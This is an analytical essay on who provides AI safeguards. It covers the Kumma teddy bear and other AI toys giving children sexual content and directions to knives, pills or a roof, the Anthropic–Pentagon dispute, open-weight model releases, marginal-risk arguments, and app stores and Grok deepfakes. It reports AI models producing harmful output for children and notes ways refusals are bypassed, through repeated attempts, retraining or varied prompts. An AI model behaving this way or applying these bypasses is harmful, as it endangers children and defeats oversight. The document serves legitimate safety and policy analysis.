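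Missing disclosure does not prove that companies skipped the tests. The researchers recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They ran no tests of their own, read documents only in English and Mandarin, and received substantive corrections from only four of the 30 companies. Some of the 25 agents may have passed excellent tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Even so, a deployer should not reduce its own checks because of tests it has not seen. If it wants to rely on those tests, it should ask for the results, in confidence if necessary.

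Nearly all the agents depended on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A fault in one family could appear in many products at once, including products whose makers assumed the model was sound. This concentration also makes testing easier, because evaluators can learn about many products by studying a few models, though they would still have to test what each deployer added.

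### The Kumma teddy bear

The Kumma teddy bear is an example of what can go wrong when a developer and a toymaker each leave a check to the other. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold the plush bear with a speaker inside for $99 and gave no age range. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose other companies' models on a web page.

PIRG bought Kumma and three other AI toys for tests it published in November 2025, but one toy could not stay online long enough to be useful. Murray and colleagues asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, both in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes advised the user to ask an adult. When it ran on a model from the French developer Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions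 for lighting a match and warned that matches were for grown-ups.

In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to offer a little information and then change the subject, but its safeguards failed in long ones. After a researcher raised one sexual topic, the bear discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up other sexual topics itself, including teacher-student role-play.

The testers were adults who pursued these subjects on purpose, and PIRG accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show what Kumma could do, but not how often it did so with children. Still, a child who repeated one word from an older sibling might have started the same kind of conversation.

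OpenAI had already warned about part of this problem in August 2025, when it wrote publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A toymaker that had read the statement could have ended or reset each conversation after a few minutes. Miko 3, a small robot in the same tests, remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. A third toy, Curio's Grok, stayed within clear limits even in long conversations. PIRG could not establish exactly which models these two toys used, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the toymakers and how much from the models.

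OpenAI had made FoloToy responsible, in writing, for protecting children. FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards, and it seems to have left, without saying so, much of the bear's behaviour to a model built for adults. One long conversation with the bear would probably have exposed the fault, and either company could have tested it this way at almost no cost. Instead, PIRG did so after the toy was on sale.

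OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. OpenAI said its rules apply to every developer who uses its interface and that it monitors and enforces them (Fox Business, *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). FoloToy took its AI toys off the market and promised a safety audit of all its products. The bear was back on sale before the end of November, after what FoloToy described as a full week of rigorous review. FoloToy said it had strengthened its moderation and child-safety safeguards.

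The web page for choosing Kumma's model now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, so Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the suspension seemed to be over. Neither company answered his questions. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, or regained access under another name, and a parent had no way to tell which.

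Even an effective suspension covers only one developer's models. Kumma could already run on Mistral's models, one of which explained how to light a match. Cutting off a customer can protect the developer's reputation without making the customer's product safer, unless the customer also loses sales or changes the product.

FoloToy changed the product. Ars Technica reported that PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025 and found that it no longer gave instructions for matches or discussed sexual kinks. In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, and Kumma cut off even long inappropriate conversations, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had replaced the default model and added its own safeguards at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. FoloToy ought to know, because if the improvement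 came mostly from the new model, another change of model could undo it.

Other toymakers had not learned from the case. In the 2026 tests, GoLabs' AI Panda produced a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a rigorous review after the first failure. The filters in both toys again became less reliable as conversations continued, more than a year after OpenAI had described that weakness.

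One set of tests can also miss dangerous responses. The AI toy Miko 3 had refused most of PIRG's questions about dangerous objects in 2025. But when a tester for Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, posed as a child and asked for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested "Your roof or a window", as Education Week reported in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable".

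Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged in November 2026 (Belsky, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, 2026). California is due to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 on 1 January 2027 (toynews-online.biz, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards*, 2026). Consumer advocates want more states to ban such toys because they say the public cannot rely on corporations to judge their safety (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026). A sales ban does not depend on the developer or the toymaker to make a toy safe, but it would also keep Kumma off the shelves even though its maker has apparently fixed it.

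### How developers find out what customers are making

OpenAI says that it monitors its services and runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent. Yet it acted against FoloToy only after PIRG published its report. The classifiers may have missed the conversations, or OpenAI may have received alerts and not followed them up. The text may also have seemed acceptable, since sexual role-play may be allowed in a tool for adult novelists, and a classifier that processes only the text cannot detect that a teddy bear is speaking it.

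Developers could ask at sign-up whether a product is for minors. In March 2026 PIRG tested how easily a stranger could get access to the leading models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not stop the testers.

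The sign-up question could still make monitoring much easier. Suppose 50 of a developer's customers make toys and 2,000 make products for adults that legitimately produce sexual text. If a classifier flags all 2,050 accounts, the developer's staff must review an average of 41 accounts for each toymaker they find. If 40 of the toymakers declared their products at sign-up, the staff can start with those 40 and apply stricter filters to them from the first day. Some customers would lie, but the developer would then have a simple reason to close their accounts.

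The developers' own age limits make the lack of questions harder to defend. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18, but a toymaker can build the same technology into a product for three-year-olds. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, says AI companies are leaving child safety to unvetted third parties and walking away. OpenAI replied that all developers who use its technology must uphold its strict policies on minors, and that it takes action against those who break them.

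OpenAI's approach is reasonable in that the toymaker knows the child's age and can test the finished toy, and some toymakers do this well. Google's approach is simpler. It forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini. If the claims are true, allowing such products and checking them would protect children better than a ban Google doesn't enforce.

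Monitoring also depends on whether the developer stores conversations. A developer that agrees to store none of a customer's conversations can still filter each message as it arrives, but its staff could not go back to see how an hour-long conversation went wrong or check a parent's complaint. The toymaker would have to keep the records for anyone to investigate.

The recordings from toys are of children, which is a strong reason to keep less data. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), American senators complained that sellers of AI toys disclose little about how they collect, keep and use children's data. A developer and a toymaker therefore need to agree on who holds which records and for how long. If each leaves this to the other, they may end up with two copies of a child's conversations or none.

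### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A small toymaker usually has to accept a developer's usage policy as it stands, but the US Defense Department is a large enough customer to object. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and the two then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

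After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the department. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials more typically apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments.

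The Pentagon's case is partly that it needs reliable suppliers and need not depend on an AI company whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, as Eastman (2026) summarizes it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. There is also a democratic argument for its position. Legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and they answer to the public in ways that a private company does not. If each supplier added its own limits, the rules of war could depend on which software the military used.

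One argument for Anthropic's position is that a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the developer is well placed to know that. Law can also be slow to address new technology. A developer that agrees to "all lawful purposes" relies on legislators to have foreseen the danger, on the department to obey the law and on courts to learn of any breach in time. When operations are secret, outsiders can confirm very little of this. Secrecy also weakens Anthropic's alternative of setting limits in its own policy, because the company might never find out that the military had broken them. The limits would then depend mainly on the department's willingness to keep its promise.

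Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful and called the department's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her ruling lets the department reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. The department may not punish the company for refusing to change its terms by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it.

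On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk under the law. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering seeking further review.

The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. They do not settle whether a usage policy or the law should set the limits on military AI. In practice, that may depend on Anthropic's competitors. Both rulings leave the department free to stop using Claude, so Anthropic's limits can restrain it only if other developers of comparable models insist on similar ones. If one of them allows its model to be used for all lawful purposes, the department can buy from that company and be limited only by the law and the military's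 own rules.

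## Open-weight release and the safeguards that stay behind

OpenAI could cut off FoloToy because the bear's conversations ran through OpenAI's interface. A developer gives up that power when it releases an *open-weight model*. It publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so other people can run and alter copies on their own machines. Whoever runs a copy then decides which safeguards it has.

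### What survives the download

The developer of a hosted model can use at least six kinds of safeguard. Only the first in this table is part of the weights.

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Comes with the model, but further training can undo it |
| Filters on questions and answers | Missing unless the new operator adds them |
| Account checks | The developer no longer knows who uses the model |
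| Monitoring | The developer sees nothing, though a new operator can watch its own users |
| Suspension | The developer can end a licence but cannot switch off a copy |
| Withdrawal or repair | The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or update old copies |

Monitoring, filters and bans depend on controlling access to the model, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Refusal training stays in a model after its weights are released, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past this by trying again a few times, without having to reverse the training.

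A developer can also build a safeguard into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biological knowledge for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. This should last longer than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, though a capable attacker may be able to do that too.

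An honest company that downloads a model can largely replace the safeguards it loses. Suppose the toy fox's maker switches from a rented model to a downloaded one and loses the developer's filter. Two of the earlier example's three independent safeguards would remain, so ten bad answers in a thousand would reach a child instead of one. The toymaker could add a second filter of its own. It could also keep the children's conversations on its own servers, and nobody could change the model after the company had finished testing it. A criminal who downloads the same model will add no filters and may also remove the refusals.

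### What the developers ask of deployers

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tells developers and businesses that in some contexts they "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its hosted products. It also warns them not to show users the models' written reasoning without filtering or summarising it, because that reasoning may break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning to look acceptable, so that deployers could monitor it for misbehaviour.

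The card also reports a test in which the model had instructions not to say "access granted" and a user tried to trick it into saying the phrase. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78 per cent of the time and the smaller one 64 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, which OpenAI hosted. A toymaker can conclude that an instruction to avoid medical topics would protect children less well on gpt-oss than on o4-mini, and that the toy needs a separate filter.

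The terms of use cover much less than the model card. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lists no forbidden uses, and added a two-sentence *Usage Policy* that requires only compliance with applicable law. Customers who use OpenAI's hosted models must promise to "keep minors safe", but a toymaker that downloads gpt-oss makes no such promise.

Meta took a stricter approach in 2025 with Llama 4. In the model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses technology companies' terms, Meta warns that such models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation". It supplies three protective tools, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, and tells developers they should use them. According to the catalogue entry for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, all of Meta's demonstration software includes these tools by default.

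Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids many uses, including malware, weapons development, fraud and the unlicensed practice of medicine. It also forbids users to remove safety measures or hide known dangers of their product from the people who use it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes this policy part of the contract.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was the most capable at hacking of the open-weight models that British and American officials had tested by then. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives results on dozens of benchmarks but has no section on safety and does not ask deployers to add safeguards. In a footnote about a coding test that includes cybersecurity tasks, Moonshot reports how often its competitors' models refused or handed over to a fallback. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks.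 Moonshot gives no such figure for Kimi K3. The card links to a longer technical report, but a deployer who reads only the card will not learn what the model refuses to do.

The licence from Moonshot AI requires users to obey the law and disclaims all liability for what the model produces, but it does not list forbidden uses. Its detailed conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a very large product must display the name "Kimi K3".

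### Whether anyone can enforce a licence

A policy like Meta's has more legal force than a model card. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the out-of-scope uses listed in a model card do not bind anyone. If a known company stripped the safety measures from Llama 4 and sold the result, Meta could accuse it of breach of contract. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier Llama 3 licence allowed Meta to end a user's rights for any breach and require the user to delete the model.

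But Meta has to learn of the breach first, and it cannot see what happens on other people's machines. It relies on others to notice breaches and report them by email. It also cannot delete copies itself. A fraudster who already risks prison is unlikely to worry about a licence. The terms therefore have most influence on established companies, which have the most to lose from a lawsuit and are probably the least inclined to help criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

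Moonshot may have more influence than its short licence suggests. The large hosting companies that must negotiate with it can filter requests and suspend accounts, and Moonshot could make those safeguards a condition of the deal. The published licence does not mention such a condition.

Meta has since moved towards the simpler kind of licence, releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The old list was so hard to enforce that dropping it may make little difference to criminals, but honest deployers lose a clear statement of what the developer considers dangerous.

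### The marginal-risk argument

If neither the developer nor the licence can stop misuse of a downloaded model, why release it? A common answer is that the release would hardly change anything. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The argument has three premises:

1. People who want to do a particular harm can already get the help they need.
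2. This release would add little to that help.
3. A release that adds little risk is acceptable, given its benefits.

The reasoning is sound in simple cases. In the earlier virology example, refusing to answer would no longer be worthwhile if more than 90 per cent of attackers could get an equally good answer elsewhere.

OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss and tested the second premise more rigorously than is usual. It trained versions of the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, imitating an attacker with expertise, data and ample computing power. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered version. The altered gpt-oss had web browsing and extra training, while the existing models had neither, so the comparison if anything overstated gpt-oss's advance over them.

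The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI had started by comparing the model mainly with one from DeepSeek. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

OpenAI relied on both marginal risk and its internal safety group's conclusion that the altered models stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and hacking. That threshold does not rise when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

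The first premise is easy to get wrong, because a capability can exist without being available to an attacker. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The scores would therefore be weak evidence if Moonshot argued that Kimi K3 gives the world nothing new.

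Kimi K3 was a clear advance on other open models. GLM-5.2, the previous leader, had reached only step 11, and it scored 24 per cent to Kimi K3's 32 on a test of exploiting software flaws. A fair baseline for the argument is therefore the help an attacker can actually get, which includes everything open models can do but only what closed models' safeguards fail to block. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly treats added risk as minimal when the capabilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

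### Ten releases that each add 3 per cent

The third premise has a different problem, which is that small increases compound. Suppose existing tools lead to 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and a rule permits any release that would raise the current number by no more than 5 per cent. If ten developers each release a model that raises it by 3 per cent, every release complies with the rule. But each increase builds on the one before, so the yearly number grows to 100 × 1.03¹⁰, or about 134, a total increase of 34 per cent.

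The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection in general terms, noting that small increases can compound into a large one even if each seems acceptable. This is a version of the problem of many hands, since each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 3 per cent.

Regulators could instead measure every release against the original 100. The second release would then fail, because the two releases together bring the total to about 106. But this would block the second developer for an increase that the first developer half caused, and someone would have to decide when to start counting.

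The objection also depends on each release adding something new. If all ten models helped the same attackers in the same way, the first might add three attacks and the others almost none, leaving the total near 103. The results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which were released only a month apart, suggest that successive releases are not duplicates. But these results are test scores, and nobody has measured how much each release raises the actual number of attacks.

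Defences may also improve in the meantime. If defenders cut attacks by 3 per cent after each release, ten releases would leave the total at about 99. A developer that repeatedly uses the marginal-risk argument is therefore counting on banks, hospitals and software companies to keep up, although it may never have asked them whether they can. A developer that accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defences belong outside the model relies on them in the same way.

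### The case for openness

Supporters of open release also argue that closed models have their own risks. An industry open letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August points out that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Staufer and colleagues' finding that nearly all prominent agents depend on three families of models supports this concern. Open models can spread the risk if deployers do not all use the same one.

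On this view, the safeguard is the many researchers who can examine an open model. The letter compares AI with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison works well for faults that hurt the deployer. If a researcher discovers that a model gives children bad medical advice, the toymaker has good reason to install a corrected version. The comparison works less well for misuse, because a criminal using a model to write malware would not want to replace it with a safer one.

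Another argument for open release is that defenders need open models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small security team can afford that, but so can an attacker. Open release therefore relies on defenders as the safeguard, and they have to use the model at least as effectively as attackers do.

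The competition argument for open models is about power more than accidents or crime. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If a few companies control advanced AI, they can raise prices, cut off customers or decide which uses to allow, and competition is the safeguard against that. A marginal-risk test that counts only misuse leaves out this benefit, as does the 34 per cent figure in the example.

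These replies show that withholding a model also has drawbacks, even when the model is dangerous, but they do not show that a particular release is safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) favours a balance of open and proprietary models but concedes it is unclear how much extra risk the open ones pose.

### Governments and open models in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders are again the safeguard, and they must use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar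 abilities without restrictions. An organisation that takes a year to update its software will not benefit much from a four-month lead.

Official tests have found refusals that depend heavily on how a user asks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to exploit real software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI tried only different prompts, so it regards these results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model. Z.ai, the developer, had reported no results on safeguards.

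Deployers and defenders can learn from such tests, but the tests do not stop a release. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights, and Moonshot then published them.

The American government has mostly left open models alone. The Biden administration advised that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for testing advanced models before release. In August, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that these reviews would be voluntary and would exempt open-weight models, but that officials were considering including them.

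MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to exempting open-weight models from the review. The exemption would apparently cover both American models and the Chinese models that many American companies use. His proposal would make a government reviewer one of the safeguards. That seems more useful for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can correct a mistake once the weights are released. But a voluntary review can't stop a developer that declines to take part from releasing a model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them.

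Anthropic wants developers to remain a safeguard. In September it argued that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to build more open models. Both companies have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones. Anthropic can filter the use of its own models but cannot make Z.ai do the same.

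Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open-weight models. These would give honest deployers a better model to start from. But an attacker can choose the least protected model of similar ability, so one careless developer could cancel much of the benefit.

Developers could at least test their models more thoroughly before publishing the weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluation, and most met none.

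Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposes releasing models in stages. According to SmarterX, customers would first use a model through a monitored interface, and the developer would widen access towards a full release only as the evidence supported it. The early stages would let the developer see how people misuse the model while it could still intervene. But they would not show what attackers could do after removing the model's refusals. The developer would therefore also need to alter a copy as an attacker would and test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, before releasing the weights, because it cannot undo that release.

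## App stores, model hosts and social networks as safeguards

Most people will never run an open-weight model. They will use an app or website built on one, which they will probably find through an app store, a search engine or a social network. These platforms can still cut a harmful product off from most of its customers after the developer has lost control of the model.

### Few stores, many apps

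Outside China, most people get their phone apps from one of two stores, Apple's or Google's. A rule that both companies enforce affects every app maker who wants to reach those people, even one that uses a false name and operates from a country whose courts will not help. Both stores can refuse an app, remove it later, close the maker's account and stop handling its payments. A phone owner who can't find an app in the store has fewer places to look than a buyer refused by one DNA supplier, who can try many others.

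An app store usually knows more about how a maker describes an app than about how people use it. For example, a function advertised for putting a customer's face on the hero of a film poster can also put a classmate's face on a naked body, and the store's reviewer won't learn this from the poster. Unlike a model that writes a phishing email, however, the store can test the harmful use itself.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found 420 face-swapping apps in Apple's and Google's stores and tested 155 of them, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*. In 70 per cent of the tested apps, no technical safeguard stopped the researchers from placing a face on a nude image, although none of the apps openly advertised this. If each test takes half an hour, one person could test all 420 apps in about six weeks, so Apple and Google could have known much more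 than they did. They would have to repeat the tests, though, because a developer that runs an app's software on its own servers can change what the app does after the store has approved it.

Stores also rely on app makers' promises. Each maker agrees to the store's rules and answers questions that help to set the app's age rating. If the store trusts those answers and a parent assumes that the rating comes from a real check, the maker may be the only party that has looked at how the app behaves. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American research group, examined "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude or nearly nude pictures of real people. Apple had rated some of them suitable for children as young as four, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. A parent who relied on that rating would have been worse off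 than one with no rating. Michelle Kuppersmith, who runs the organisation behind TTP, said that Apple and Google "are supposed to be vetting the apps in their stores".

An app store loses money when it removes a popular app, because it takes a share of what customers pay inside the app.

### Whether the law should make platforms responsible

The main argument for legal duties on platforms is that authorities can find them and enforce the law against them. The people who run nudify websites are often anonymous or outside the victim's country, but Google and the payment companies have offices, assets and lawyers there. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose duties of care for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They argue that European rules apply only after the harm has occurred, depend on victims to find and report the images,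 and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites.

The evidence comes from a search in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures or intrusive photographs. The search found results for 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That count includes outdated search results, some for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The names of 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. These pages need not contain any fake images, so a rule about removing images would miss them.

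The search also showed that Google still returned results from the deepfake site CFAKE for ten of the politicians almost four months after authorities seized it in June. A search engine can drop a whole seized site without judging any picture on it, so requiring this would carry little risk of removing lawful material.

Most decisions are harder, and a platform that is penalised for leaving a bad app up, but not for taking a good one down, will tend to remove too much. Suppose a store earns $500 a year from a photo app and would pay $25,000 if the app turned out to be illegal. A store that considered only money would remove the app once it put the chance of a penalty above 2 per cent. If it removed 100 apps that each carried a chance of just over 2 per cent, about 98 of them would be lawful. These might include apps for trying on clothes or teaching anatomy. Their makers would lose business,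 and most customers would not know the apps had been removed.

Shultz and colleagues suggest a "failure to prevent" offence on the British model, which could reduce this problem. British law makes a company liable if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A store with a similar defence could keep a doubtful app after testing it properly, without risking $25,000 if the test turned out to be wrong. But somebody would have to define proper testing, and a vague standard would push cautious companies back towards removing doubtful apps.

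Another objection is that if two companies decide which programs most people can install, they can also remove an app for commercial reasons or because a government dislikes what its users say. The staff and software that find nudify apps could also look for protest apps. Publishing reasons for removals and allowing independent appeals would help, though a six-month appeal may come too late for a small company. The objection is weaker for nudify apps, which few people would defend, than for most software, but the same system will later handle more disputed categories.

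Undressing websites also remain available after the stores remove the apps. In 2024, San Francisco sued 16 such websites, which had drawn 200 million visits in six months. The proposal includes companies that provide hosting, domain names and payment processing because websites depend on them. Removing an app is probably most useful for deterring casual users, such as a teenager who would install it on impulse but would not go looking for a foreign website.

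### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk controlled both the social network X and xAI, the company that developed Grok, a chatbot available on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that in January 2026, users discovered that Grok would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images without those people's consent. The images spread rapidly on X and showed celebrities, politicians, women who were not public figures and, reportedly, children.

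Musk's companies trained the model, built the image tool and ran the network that offered it, so no outsider had to approve the tool before X's users could try it. X also had less reason to act against Grok than against an unrelated company's app, because restricting Grok would have meant admitting a fault in a sister company's product.

Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Grok sexualised an estimated 3.5 million people, but the Politico article she cites reported 3 million deepfakes in 11 days. The number of people was probably much lower, because one user can make dozens of pictures of the same woman. Grok was still producing about 270,000 images a day. American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but at that rate Grok would have produced more than half a million new ones by the first deadline. A safeguard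 in the image tool would have had to work only once per request, without having to keep up with every copy as removal did.

Italy's privacy authority had warned by 8 January that such images could seriously breach data protection law and might be criminal. Governments in Britain, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It argued that X might not have properly assessed the risks before introducing Grok's image features in Europe.

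In February, data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain began their own inquiries. Ireland's inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for using people's personal data, built data protection into the product's design and carried out the required impact assessment. Data protection law has an advantage over rules about harmful content, because a regulator does not have to decide whether a picture is obscene if the company had no right to process the woman's photograph that way. In May 2026 Privacy International still described the investigations as a test of whether European law could restrain such tools.

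California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI. In late November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, over its handling of sexualised images on Grok.

xAI had meanwhile promised to tighten its controls. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI then took down the links that Wired had uncovered. That dealt with the pictures a journalist had happened to find, but a company that runs both the generator and the site should be able to search for the rest without outside help.

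Apple and Google were the main private companies outside Musk's control that could have put pressure on xAI, because both offered Grok in their stores. Sherman reports that they still offered it in December 2026. Removing Grok would have taken a general-purpose chatbot away from honest users and started a conflict with a powerful company, whereas few people would miss an obscure face-swapping app. The stores may therefore be least willing to act against the products that can do the most harm. A milder option was to give xAI a deadline for disabling the feature.

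### What Apple and Google did about nudify apps

The stores also handled the smaller apps badly, though these were an easier case. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, from January 2026, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. An analytics firm estimated that customers had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million on them. In April, the group's *Dangerous by Design* reported 483 million downloads and $122 million in spending for the apps in a second investigation. The two sets of figures can't be added together because the same apps may appear in both.

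Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps* explains that the $117 million consists of subscriptions and purchases inside the apps. Some customers presumably paid for harmless features, such as ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google keep only a commission, usually between 15 and 30 per cent, which would be $18 million to $35 million for the two companies together. That is very little for either of them, so they seem more likely to have given the problem too little attention than to have wanted the income.

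A figure more than 30 times the earlier total appeared in October. Sherman cites a TTP finding that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". If that includes all spending on Grok, most of it may be unrelated to nude images, and it cannot be compared with the revenue from specialised apps. It may still show how much revenue a store would lose by removing a major chatbot.

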